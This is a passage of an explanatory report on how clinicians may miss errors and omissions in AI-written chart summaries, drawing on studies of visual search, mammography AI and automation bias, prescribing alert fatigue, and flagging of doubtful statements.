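The catch rate can also fall even if reviewers stay just as attentive. A better model may remove the obvious errors first, leaving ones that are harder to notice. In this invented example, reviewers always catch 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Catch rate | Residual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 40 | 66% | 34 |
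| New model | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |

The catch rate drops from 66% to 50% even though the reviewers are as careful as before, so a manager might mistakenly blame complacency. With equally careful reviewers, the number of missed errors can rise only if the new model makes more errors of some kind. For example, a more fluent model could make 10 obvious errors and 60 subtle ones. That would be fewer errors in total than the old model made, but the same reviewers would miss 43 of them instead of 34.

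The emergency summaries that Williams and colleagues studied show some sign of a shift toward omissions. If each summary counts once for each kind of error it contains, omissions made up a third of the older model's errors and nearly half of the newer one's.

In laboratory searches, some misses depend more on the target than on a lapse of attention. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people saw the same displays twice. In displays that paired an easy target with a hard one, people missed the same target both times almost twice as often as chance predicted (12.8% against 6.8%), especially the hard one. A second reading of a chart summary may likewise do little to catch an error that was hard to see the first time.

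A hospital cannot tell from the number of corrections whether reviewers missed errors because the errors were harder to find or because the reviewers were paying less attention. To find out, it would have to give reviewers the same errors when errors are rare and when they are common. Evans and colleagues made this kind of comparison by using the same mammograms in the clinic and in the study session, so harder cases cannot explain their result.

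### A wrong drug, a wrong date and a missing allergy

Attention helps more when the evidence of an error is in the summary itself. Suppose a patient takes hydroxyzine for itching, and the summary lists hydralazine, a blood pressure drug with a similar name, "for itching". The line contradicts itself, so a doctor who reads it carefully can catch the error without opening the chart, but one who skims will probably miss it. Complacency and low prevalence both make doctors more likely to miss errors of this kind.

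A summary might date a patient's last colonoscopy to 2021 when it took place in 2012. Nothing in the line looks wrong, so a doctor could reread it without suspecting that the patient is overdue for another. To catch the error, she has to check the colonoscopy report. The line at least shows which report to check, and a link would take her to it.

When a summary omits something, the doctor has no false statement to notice or check. For example, a summary might leave out that the patient once had a severe reaction to the dye used in some CT scans. Links to sources do not help, because they lead only from statements in the summary to the notes behind them. A doctor could follow every link and never open the note that records the reaction.

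To catch a reaction missing from the summary, a reviewer has to open the right note, recognize that the reaction matters and notice that the summary lacks it. If her chances of completing these steps are 20%, 80% and 90%, she catches about 14% of such omissions. Perfect attention to the summary would improve only the last step and raise the figure to 16%. If she opened the right note twice as often instead, she would catch 29%.

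Some omissions leave a visible gap. If a summary mentions atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, but no drug to prevent clots, many doctors will ask why. If it omits a past reaction to contrast dye, nothing looks missing, because most patients have never had one.

Looking for omissions is also a low-prevalence search, even when every summary contains some. If four of a chart's 300 notes record something important that the summary left out, only 1.3% of the notes contain a target. A doctor who opens ten notes at random will most likely find none of the four, and may conclude that the summary is complete.

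How often a doctor expects errors affects how many she misses, as does the true error rate. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers falsely told searchers that they had missed some targets, and the searchers then found more of the real ones. Doctors rarely hear about the omissions they miss, so omissions can seem rare even when they are common.

### From images to text

The experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled used medical images, luggage, objects, shapes and single letters, and none tested prose. The closest evidence about text comes from a study of email, *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018). Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", in which people become more likely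 to miss the remaining attacks as automatic filters remove more of them.

The paradox concerns the share of attacks that succeed. The number that succeed can still be higher when attacks are more common. A participant at the 1% rate received only three attacks, while one at the 20% rate received 60 and would have let more than three through by missing four, or about 7%.

Errors in clinical summaries are harder to recognize than email attacks because they can take almost any form, whereas the emails often contain warning signs that people can learn. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people looked both for specific objects and for anything in a broad category. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific objects. This suggests that a doctor told to look for "any mistake" will do worse than one told to compare the drug list with the prescriptions.

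None of these experiments used clinical summaries, and it is not obvious whether prevalence in summaries should be measured per sentence or per note. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, hallucinations were rare per sentence but probably common per note. A doctor reviewing such notes would therefore be looking for rare targets when judging each sentence separately, but not when judging each note as a whole. If a tool makes errors in 2% of its summaries, errors are rare by either measure.

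Search experiments also made finding the target the participants' main task. A doctor usually reads a summary to learn about the patient, and notices errors only along the way. She could therefore miss errors at a higher rate than participants missed targets, even when errors are common.

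## What computer-aided detection in radiology shows

Radiologists have used computer-aided detection (CAD) software to help them search for rare targets, such as cancers, for more than twenty years. CAD marks suspicious areas on medical images, but it also marks some healthy tissue and misses some cancers. A missed cancer is like an omission from a chart summary, because in both cases the software fails to flag something important in the source. Biopsies and follow-up eventually reveal many of these cancers, so researchers can measure how often radiologists find the ones that the software missed.

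### How radiologists use the marks

A CAD program analyses a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and outlines each area that could be cancer. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to read the image without CAD first, then again with the program's outlines. The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and some researchers proposed replacing one of them with CAD.

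The software's marks can prevent only some kinds of miss. Wolfe describes a traditional classification, based on eye tracking, that divides missed abnormalities into three groups of roughly equal size: those the radiologist never looks at, those she glances at for less than about half a second, and those she studies but judges harmless. A mark can draw her eyes to a spot she overlooked, but it probably helps less if she has already examined the spot and dismissed it, especially since most marks in screening are false.

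### The record of older CAD

The clearest early warning came from Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with the software's output. Thirty sets contained a cancer, and the researchers chose them so that the output was wrong for half. The results were unexpected, so 19 other readers examined the same cases without the software. The readers with CAD found a significantly smaller share of the cancers than those without it, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had not marked correctly.

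The two groups were different people, so a difference in skill could explain part of the gap. It could also explain why the gap was widest for those cancers, if they were harder to see. But the result fits a simple explanation, that readers took a missing mark as evidence that nothing was there.

According to Kunar, studies by Fenton and colleagues and by Lehman and colleagues found that CAD also did little to improve cancer detection in everyday screening. Lehman's 2015 study covered 271 radiologists at 66 facilities and more than 300,000 patients. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the study as finding that CAD did not improve the radiologists' performance and that sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was significantly lower with it. American clinics nevertheless used CAD for more than 70% of screening mammograms, at an estimated cost of over $400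 million a year. Kunar points out that developers usually tested the software on image sets with many cancers, whereas North American screening finds only three or four per 1,000 women.

An average effect near zero can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes a trial in which CAD made no difference overall to how many abnormalities readers found. Alberdi's team reanalysed the data and found that the software helped in some cases and did harm in others, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case.

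### Marks in the wrong place and cancers with no mark

In experiments published in 2017, Kunar and her colleagues trained people with no medical background to look for cancers in mammograms, with and without CAD. Cancers were rare in the experiments, which makes people more likely to miss them even without software. Participants found more cancers with correct CAD marks than without CAD, but missed many more when the mark was in the wrong place or missing. Kunar attributes this to automation bias, in which participants came to depend on the marks in place of their own judgement.

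Her 2022 experiments compared ways of showing the marks. In both, 20 participants, mostly students, judged 1,000 mammograms under each of two conditions. One hundred contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of these cancers correctly, put the mark in the wrong place for 20 and left 20 unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

| Experiment | When the marks appeared | Cancers missed |
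|---|---|---|
| 1 | With the image | 26% |
| 1 | Only if the participant asked | 32% |
| 2 | With the image | 29% |
| 2 | After the participant's first answer | 21% |

Participants did best when they had to answer first and then always saw the marks, which is close to the American rule. This did not increase false alarms. When participants could choose whether to see the marks, they asked for them on only 34% of images and so did poorly at finding cancers, although they also raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%).

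The advantage of answering first came entirely from cancers with a mark in the wrong place. When the mark was correct, participants missed slightly more cancers by answering first than when the mark appeared with the image (11% against 6%). When there was no mark, answering first made no significant difference. Some of the advantage may not reflect better detection, because participants only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where, so anyone who mistook a wrongly marked area for a cancer got credit for finding the real one. Participants also spent only about half a second on the second look, too little for a thorough search.

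Readers who answer before seeing the CAD marks may also search less thoroughly. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew that marks would follow covered less of the image in their first search than people who had no CAD.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

Kunar's participants were novices, but experienced radiologists also follow wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

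| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70% of the last 40 mammograms. At the rates in the table, inexperienced radiologists would have been right on about 62% of them and very experienced ones on about 71%.

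All the radiologists in this study saw the same system with the same accuracy, so it cannot show that a more accurate AI makes its users less careful, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. No group started with wrong suggestions, so the study does not establish that starting with ten correct ones made the radiologists more trusting. It also had no readings without suggestions, so it does not show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

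*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Doctors might therefore accept errors in a colleague's summary as readily as errors in an AI's.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings with and without a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these images slightly less intently when using AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

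However, the AI's false alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. Of the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared a median of 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests a possible reason. On one healthy mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone. The AI marked three areas but scored them only 10 or 35 out of 100, and just two readers then marked anything. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, the same response that made them miss cancers also helped them avoid recalling healthy women.

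The study was small, and every reader saw the cases without AI first, so something other than the AI could have changed between the two rounds. Another eye-tracking study, Hall (2025), found a benefit. When the 12 radiologists in that study read 150 mammograms with AI, they looked longer at the areas containing abnormalities and were better at distinguishing cancers from healthy cases on an overall measure of accuracy. Their sensitivity and reading time did not change. Both studies' results could plausibly come from software that concentrates attention on what it marks, because this directs attention well only when the mark is in the right place.

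### Screening trials of modern AI

Reader studies deliberately include many software errors, which are much rarer in routine screening. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening* pooled studies of real screening mammograms and reported that the AI missed a cancer in 0.02% to 0.12% of examinations, depending on how suspicious an image had to look before the AI flagged it. In the test by Taib and colleagues, the AI had missed a cancer in 23% of cases, about 200 times the higher figure. Only a trial in normal screening can show whether the AI's help outweighs its harm.

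The largest such test is the Swedish MASAI trial, described in Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either screening with AI or the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination for risk from 1 to 10, and radiologists could see this score from the start. One radiologist read examinations that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading.

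*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results for the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
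|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. The difference in interval cancer rates could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the rate with AI was not meaningfully worse. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some might never have harmed the women, and finding these would raise measured sensitivity without any benefit. However, AI did not increase detection of the lowest-grade early cancers. The trial has not measured deaths from breast cancer.

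According to Hernström and colleagues, MASAI's designers showed radiologists the risk score to try to bias them usefully, making them more willing to report a cancer where cancers were common and less willing where they were rare. A separate retrospective study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found that the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If that share also held in MASAI, screening found a cancer in about 1 in 13 of the examinations with the top score and in about 1 in 1,100 of the others. Sorting the examinations therefore separated a small group in which cancers were fairly common from a large group in which they were even rarer than in screening overall.

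The radiologists often overrode the software. It flagged the riskiest 1% or so of examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them.

The benefit also did not fade as the radiologists grew used to the AI. Detection was about 20% higher with AI after the first 80,000 women and 29% higher by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software and perhaps came to trust it more, because tests on recalled women kept confirming its findings. Chance could also explain the change. But if trust did grow, detection improved along with it, which counts against assuming that more trust always makes detection worse.

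*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which the software acted as an independent third reader. The two radiologists read the images without seeing its results, so it could not bias their readings. Any examination that the software scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had found anything. Hernström and colleagues report that adding AI to radiologists' readings raised detection by only 4–5% in two earlier studies. They think MASAI may have done better partly because its radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks as they read, though the software also differed. Non-randomized studies cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* found detection increases of 17% and 18%.

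MASAI compared two complete ways of running a screening programme, so it cannot separate the effect of the marks from the effects of the risk scores or the second reading. It also did not test whether radiologists became worse at finding cancers the AI missed.

### How readers can do worse on some cancers and better overall

Software can help readers find more cancers in total even if they find fewer of the ones it misses. The outcome depends on how many cancers the software marks and how many it misses. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers' sensitivity for cancers the AI missed fell by 32 percentage points. If software marked 90% of cancers and readers had the same loss on the other 10%, they would break even by finding 3.6 percentage points more of the marked ones. In that test, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, so breaking even would have taken a gain of about 17 points on the marked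 ones.

The same arithmetic applies when the software improves. This invented example follows 1,000 women with cancer.

| | Older software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| Marked cancers | 800 | 950 |
| Marked cancers that readers find | 640 (80%) | 760 (80%) |
| Unmarked cancers | 200 | 50 |
| Unmarked cancers that readers find | 80 (40%) | 10 (20%) |
| All cancers found | 720 | 770 |

As at the invented Hospital A, readers who use the better software miss a larger share of the cancers it leaves unmarked, but they miss fewer of these cancers (40 instead of 120). They also find 50 more cancers overall.

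As software gets better at marking cancers, a reader who uses its results correctly may find a smaller share of the cancers it leaves unmarked. Suppose she thinks a faint shadow has a 10% chance of being cancer, and the software marks 80% of cancers and 10% of harmless shadows like this one. If it leaves the shadow unmarked, the chance of cancer drops to 2.4%. If the software instead marks 95% of cancers, the chance drops to 0.6%. A reader who recalls women when the chance is at least 1% would recall this woman with the older software but not with the better one. If the shadow were cancer, she would therefore miss it with the better software.

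This reasoning fails if the software has improved only on easy cancers. The study of software versions compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one, which gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. Some interval cancers probably were not visible at screening, so no software could catch them all. But a radiologist who trusted the newer version more because of its better overall record would be no better protected against missing the cancers that colleagues had tended to miss.

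A trial with good overall results can still include a group of patients who do worse. In MASAI, invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, was the only type of tumour detected less often in the AI group (31 cases against 40). That difference may well be due to chance. Groups this small are hard to study even in a trial of 106,000 women, and a smaller trial would be unlikely to detect any such harm.

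Long use of CAD may also change how doctors perform without it. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of software that marks growths during colonoscopy. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In a separate study at four Polish centres, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the centres began using AI routinely. This study compared the three months before the change with the three months after it, so differences between the patients could explain the fall. If doctors did get worse at finding adenomas without AI, a hospital that judged its software only by procedures that used it would have missed the decline.

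### Marks on an image and summaries of a chart

The research on CAD supports two parts of the argument about chart summaries: experienced clinicians can accept wrong output from software, and they can overlook something important because the software did not point it out. These studies do not test the argument's central claim, that readers miss a larger share of a better system's errors, because none of them compared more and less accurate software. In MASAI, medical AI improved results overall despite evidence that such systems can bias their users.

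Chart summaries should not be expected to do equally well for the same reasons, because CAD adds marks to an image that the radiologist still looks at, whereas a summary can take the place of a record that the doctor never opens. Readers in the study by Taib and colleagues still found 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed, because the tumours were on the screen, but a doctor who reads only the summary cannot see what it omits.

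At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI's AI group, including those the software scored as low risk. The equivalent for summaries would be for a clinician to read every chart and use the AI to check for anything she might have overlooked, which would take up most of the time that summaries save. MASAI saved time by using AI in place of many second readings, but a patient's chart seldom gets a second reading.

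The effort needed to check AI output also differs. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped in screening partly because a doctor can check a mark by looking at the area it outlines. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose can take much the same reasoning as making one. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A chart summary is harder to check than a mark but easier than a written diagnosis. If the summary links to a potassium result, a doctor can check it almost as easily as a mark, but she cannot check for omissions that way.

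Errors in CAD and in AI summaries also do different kinds of harm. CAD can only make a radiologist more or less likely to find a cancer that is already there, whereas a fabrication in a summary can add a new error to the record.

Radiologists also get more feedback than doctors who read summaries. When they recall a woman, further tests show whether they were right. When they do not, they can learn that they missed a cancer only if it is found later. Even that later evidence can be incomplete. In MASAI, the AI group had about 420 known cancers by the end of follow-up and the other group about 355, although random assignment should have given them similar numbers. Some of the difference may be chance or tumours that would never have caused symptoms, but some women in the second group probably still had undetected cancers. A screening programme invites these women back for another mammogram,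 while a fact missing from a chart summary may be noticed only if someone happens to open the right note.

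## Alert fatigue and how it differs from complacency

Long before hospitals used AI to summarize charts, their record systems warned doctors about possible prescribing mistakes. Clinicians dismiss most of these warnings. *Alert fatigue* means ignoring warnings, including correct ones, because most of them are false or unimportant. Complacency develops when a machine is usually right, so the fact that clinicians dismiss warnings does not prove that they will also stop checking AI summaries.

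### What an override means

Suppose a doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin to a patient who takes simvastatin for high cholesterol. The software compares the new order with the patient's recorded drugs and allergies, finds the pair on a list of dangerous combinations and opens a warning window. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a menu. A reminder works similarly but depends on facts such as the patient's age and diagnosis. It might appear when the doctor opens the record of a patient who is due for a flu vaccine.

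Overriding an alert can be the right decision. The patient may have tolerated the same drugs before, the allergy list may be out of date, or the doctor may plan to monitor the patient for side effects. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) argues that only unjustified overrides are a problem, such as when a doctor dismisses an alert without reading it or misunderstands it. A doctor can also make a mistake by obeying an alert and withholding a drug that the patient needs.

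### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 publications and found that clinicians overrode 49–96% of most kinds of drug alert, but only about a quarter of serious overdose warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46–96%, in 23 studies. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that clinicians using one record system in 2023 overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts.

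Many of these alerts deserved to be dismissed. In two studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, 36.5% and 39% of alerts were false. In one of the two, which examined dose warnings for patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode 68% of all alerts and 48% of the correct ones. They must have overridden nearly all of the false ones, so they were not dismissing alerts at random.

Poly and colleagues also collected experts' judgements of whether overrides were appropriate, based on patients' charts and prescribing guidelines. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across studies and depended heavily on the type of alert. Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians in outpatient care overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 60% of drug-interaction alerts. Experts judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the interaction overrides. A hospital that looked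 only at override rates would have focused on allergy alerts instead of interaction alerts.

Few overridden alerts are followed by preventable harm. In three studies covered by van der Sijs and colleagues, adverse events followed 2.3–6% of overridden alerts. Two of those studies assessed whether the events were preventable. One found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none. But a clinician may override 1,000 drug alerts a year, and at the 0.8% rate, eight of those overrides would be followed by preventable harm.

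Researchers disagree about how closely alert overrides and fatigue are connected. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, who reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts, write that clinicians' poor acceptance of alerts is often linked to fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, cautions against equating overrides with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care.

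Interviews give a better idea of what clinicians do when an alert appears. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Many recognized an alert from its title, colour or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest. Many felt they could do this quickly and accurately, and often did not feel fatigued by such alerts. An override log contains the same entry whether a doctor correctly recognized a useless alert or missed an important one that looked like it.

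### Repeated alerts and crowded visits

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may receive more alerts than they have time to sort through, or they may gradually stop responding to alerts they see repeatedly. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. They received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

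Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. If the reminders caused this drop, a clinician who went from three per visit to four would accept about 7% fewer in total (4/3 × 0.7 = 0.93), so the fourth reminder would do more harm than good. But this finding comes from comparing different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may also have received less useful ones.

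About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference to acceptance, so heavy demands within a visit seem to matter more than a busy schedule overall.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians grew tired of an alert over time. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of the six new reminders they followed. That reminder was for flu vaccines for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders are too few to settle the question. An earlier study they cite found that the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35%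 over 36 weeks, and the junior doctors in Newton's interviews also described becoming desensitized.

Clinicians respond much better to alerts that are usually relevant. Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015) concluded that the factor most often linked to clinicians' responses was the share of alarms that correctly identify a hazard, which ranged from 1% to 20% across health care. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of these alerts between 2020 and 2024, and the rate was about the same at the end as at the start. They accepted 96% of alerts for patients with no record of having taken such painkillers before, but 40% for the others, perhaps because those patients had already tolerated the drugs. The alerts were also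 rare, which may have made clinicians more likely to accept them.

### Compliance and reliance

The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system. *Compliance* is acting on a warning, and *reliance* is not taking precautions when there is no warning. A doctor who cancels an order because of an alert complies with it. If she doesn't look up drug interactions because no alert has appeared, she relies on the system. Radiologists rely on CAD in the same way when they assume an unmarked area is healthy.

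In theory, false alarms reduce compliance, and missed problems reduce reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students who tracked a moving target while watching a gauge for faults. Some students had no alarm. Others had a perfect alarm, one that gave 32 false alarms along with 40 correct ones, or one that missed 32 of 40 faults. The researchers told students which kind of mistake to expect and showed them after each trial whether they had been right.

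Students with the false alarms still responded to 93% of real faults, but they took an average of 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. They apparently checked the gauge first. Students whose alarm missed most faults caught 95% of the faults it missed, and they responded as quickly as the perfect-alarm group when it did sound. Missed faults therefore reduced students' reliance on the alarm without reducing their compliance with it.

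False alarms reduced both students' responses to the alarm and their trust in its silence. Students who had experienced false alarms did worse at the tracking task even while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system. Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes a driving experiment in which participants ignored warnings whether the system was reliable or not.

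A chart summary without warnings mainly encourages reliance. A doctor who accepts it without opening the chart assumes that nothing is wrong or missing because she sees no sign of a problem. Using a good summary tool is almost the opposite experience of using a bad alert system.

| | Alert fatigue | Complacency about summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's output | A warning | A statement that looks normal |
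| Usual accuracy of the output | Low | High |
| What clinicians learn from experience | Most warnings can be dismissed | Most statements can be accepted |
| Typical mistake | Ignoring a correct warning | Accepting a wrong or incomplete summary |
| Effect on dependence | Less compliance | More reliance |

Prescribing alerts can also encourage reliance. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 Australian medical students nine invented cases, each with one dangerous prescription. In three cases, the software correctly warned about it. In three others, the software wrongly warned about a safe prescription instead. The remaining three had no alerts.

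The students missed the dangerous prescription in 49% of cases without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 78% with incorrect ones. They also obeyed the false warnings, withholding the safe drug in 64% of cases. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and the students saw only a few, so they had little chance to develop alert fatigue. The 78% figure may overstate the effect of a missing warning, because a student who saw a false warning might have thought she had found the error and stopped looking.

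Practising doctors do not always become less careful when there is no warning. *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* (2009) found that physicians complied with reminders about preventing further heart disease, but found no evidence that they relied on them. Doctors who already know which treatments their patients need may have less reason to rely on a reminder than students with an unfamiliar case.

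### From alerts to summaries

Clinicians pay more attention to warnings that have proved useful. If they treat their own checks the same way, a doctor who rarely finds an error in a summary will check less often. The analogy is reasonable, but the alert studies don't test it. The software in most of them was usually wrong, so they cannot show that people neglect a system because it is accurate.

Studies of alert fatigue suggest that doctors pay more attention to alerts that are more accurate, as with the alerts based on patients' genes. Greater accuracy makes an alert more worth reading, but it gives doctors less reason to check a summary. A hospital therefore can't use evidence that doctors ignore bad alerts to predict much about how carefully they will check good summaries.

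The findings on crowded visits apply more directly. A doctor dealing with several reminders has less attention left for a summary, whether or not it is accurate. She would also have less for any warnings from the summary tool itself.

### Flags on doubtful statements

A summary tool could flag statements that are likely to be wrong, so that a doctor knows where to look. Suppose 1% of its statements are wrong, and it flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. In 1,000 statements, it would flag 8 of the 10 wrong ones and about 50 of the 990 correct ones. Only about one in seven flags would mark a real error.

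These flags would still be useful. If checking a statement takes one minute, she spends about 7 minutes per error found when she checks only the flagged statements, compared with 100 minutes when she checks them all. An unflagged statement has only about a 0.2% chance of being wrong.

If the tool keeps flagging 5% of correct statements, its flags become less informative as the summaries improve. The table gives figures per 1,000 statements.

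| Statements that are wrong | Flags | Flags that mark an error | Share of flags that are right | Errors without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 40 | 46% | 10 |
| 1% | 58 | 8 | 14% | 2 |
| 0.2% | 52 | 1.6 | 3% | 0.4 |

The number of false flags hardly changes, because nearly all statements are correct at every error rate. The number of correct flags falls in proportion to the errors. If *p* is the share of statements that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong statements that get a flag and *f* the share of correct statements that get one, the share of flags that are right is

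*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, the tool's false-flag rate has to fall from 5% to about 1% to keep one flag in seven correct. If it stays at 5%, the doctor has to check about 32 flags to find one error, and she might reasonably start to treat them like other useless alerts.

Flags can cause alert fatigue and complacency at the same time. Suppose that at the 1% error rate, a doctor reading without flags would catch 3 of the 10 errors. With flags, she checks every flagged statement, trusts the rest and catches 8. If she tires of false flags and checks only a quarter of them, but trusts everything without a flag, she catches 2, fewer than she would without flags. In this example, she has to check more than three eighths of the flags to benefit from them. Only trials of such signals can show whether clinicians would check that many.

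A hospital could make the tool flag fewer statements, but the tool would then miss more errors. Suppose that at the 0.2% error rate, a stricter setting flags half of the wrong statements and 0.5% of the correct ones. The doctor would see about 6 flags per 1,000 statements instead of 52, and one in six would mark a real error. But one of the two errors would have no flag, and neither setting could flag a fact that the summary left out.

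## How well clinicians catch errors in AI-written records

A clinician reviewing an AI summary usually has only the text, with no alerts or marks to respond to. To measure her catch rate, researchers must know which errors the draft contained and which remained after she signed it. Most available studies measure something else, such as how many words clinicians changed, how other doctors rated the result or how much time the tool saved.

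### Summaries of hospital stays

The studies closest to chart summaries concern the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of Epic's tool on 100 general medicine admissions to NYU Langone Health in New York. The admissions were from December 2023 and lasted four to eight days. Each had two hospital courses, one written by the patient's own doctors and one drafted by the tool using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

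Ten residents, doctors still in specialist training, edited both versions without knowing which was which. For each patient, a resident read the record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each text. The residents aimed to make each hospital course complete, concise, easy to follow and free of "confabulations", the study's word for fabrications and other false entries. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text, measured in characters. They cut about twice as much from the AI drafts as they added.

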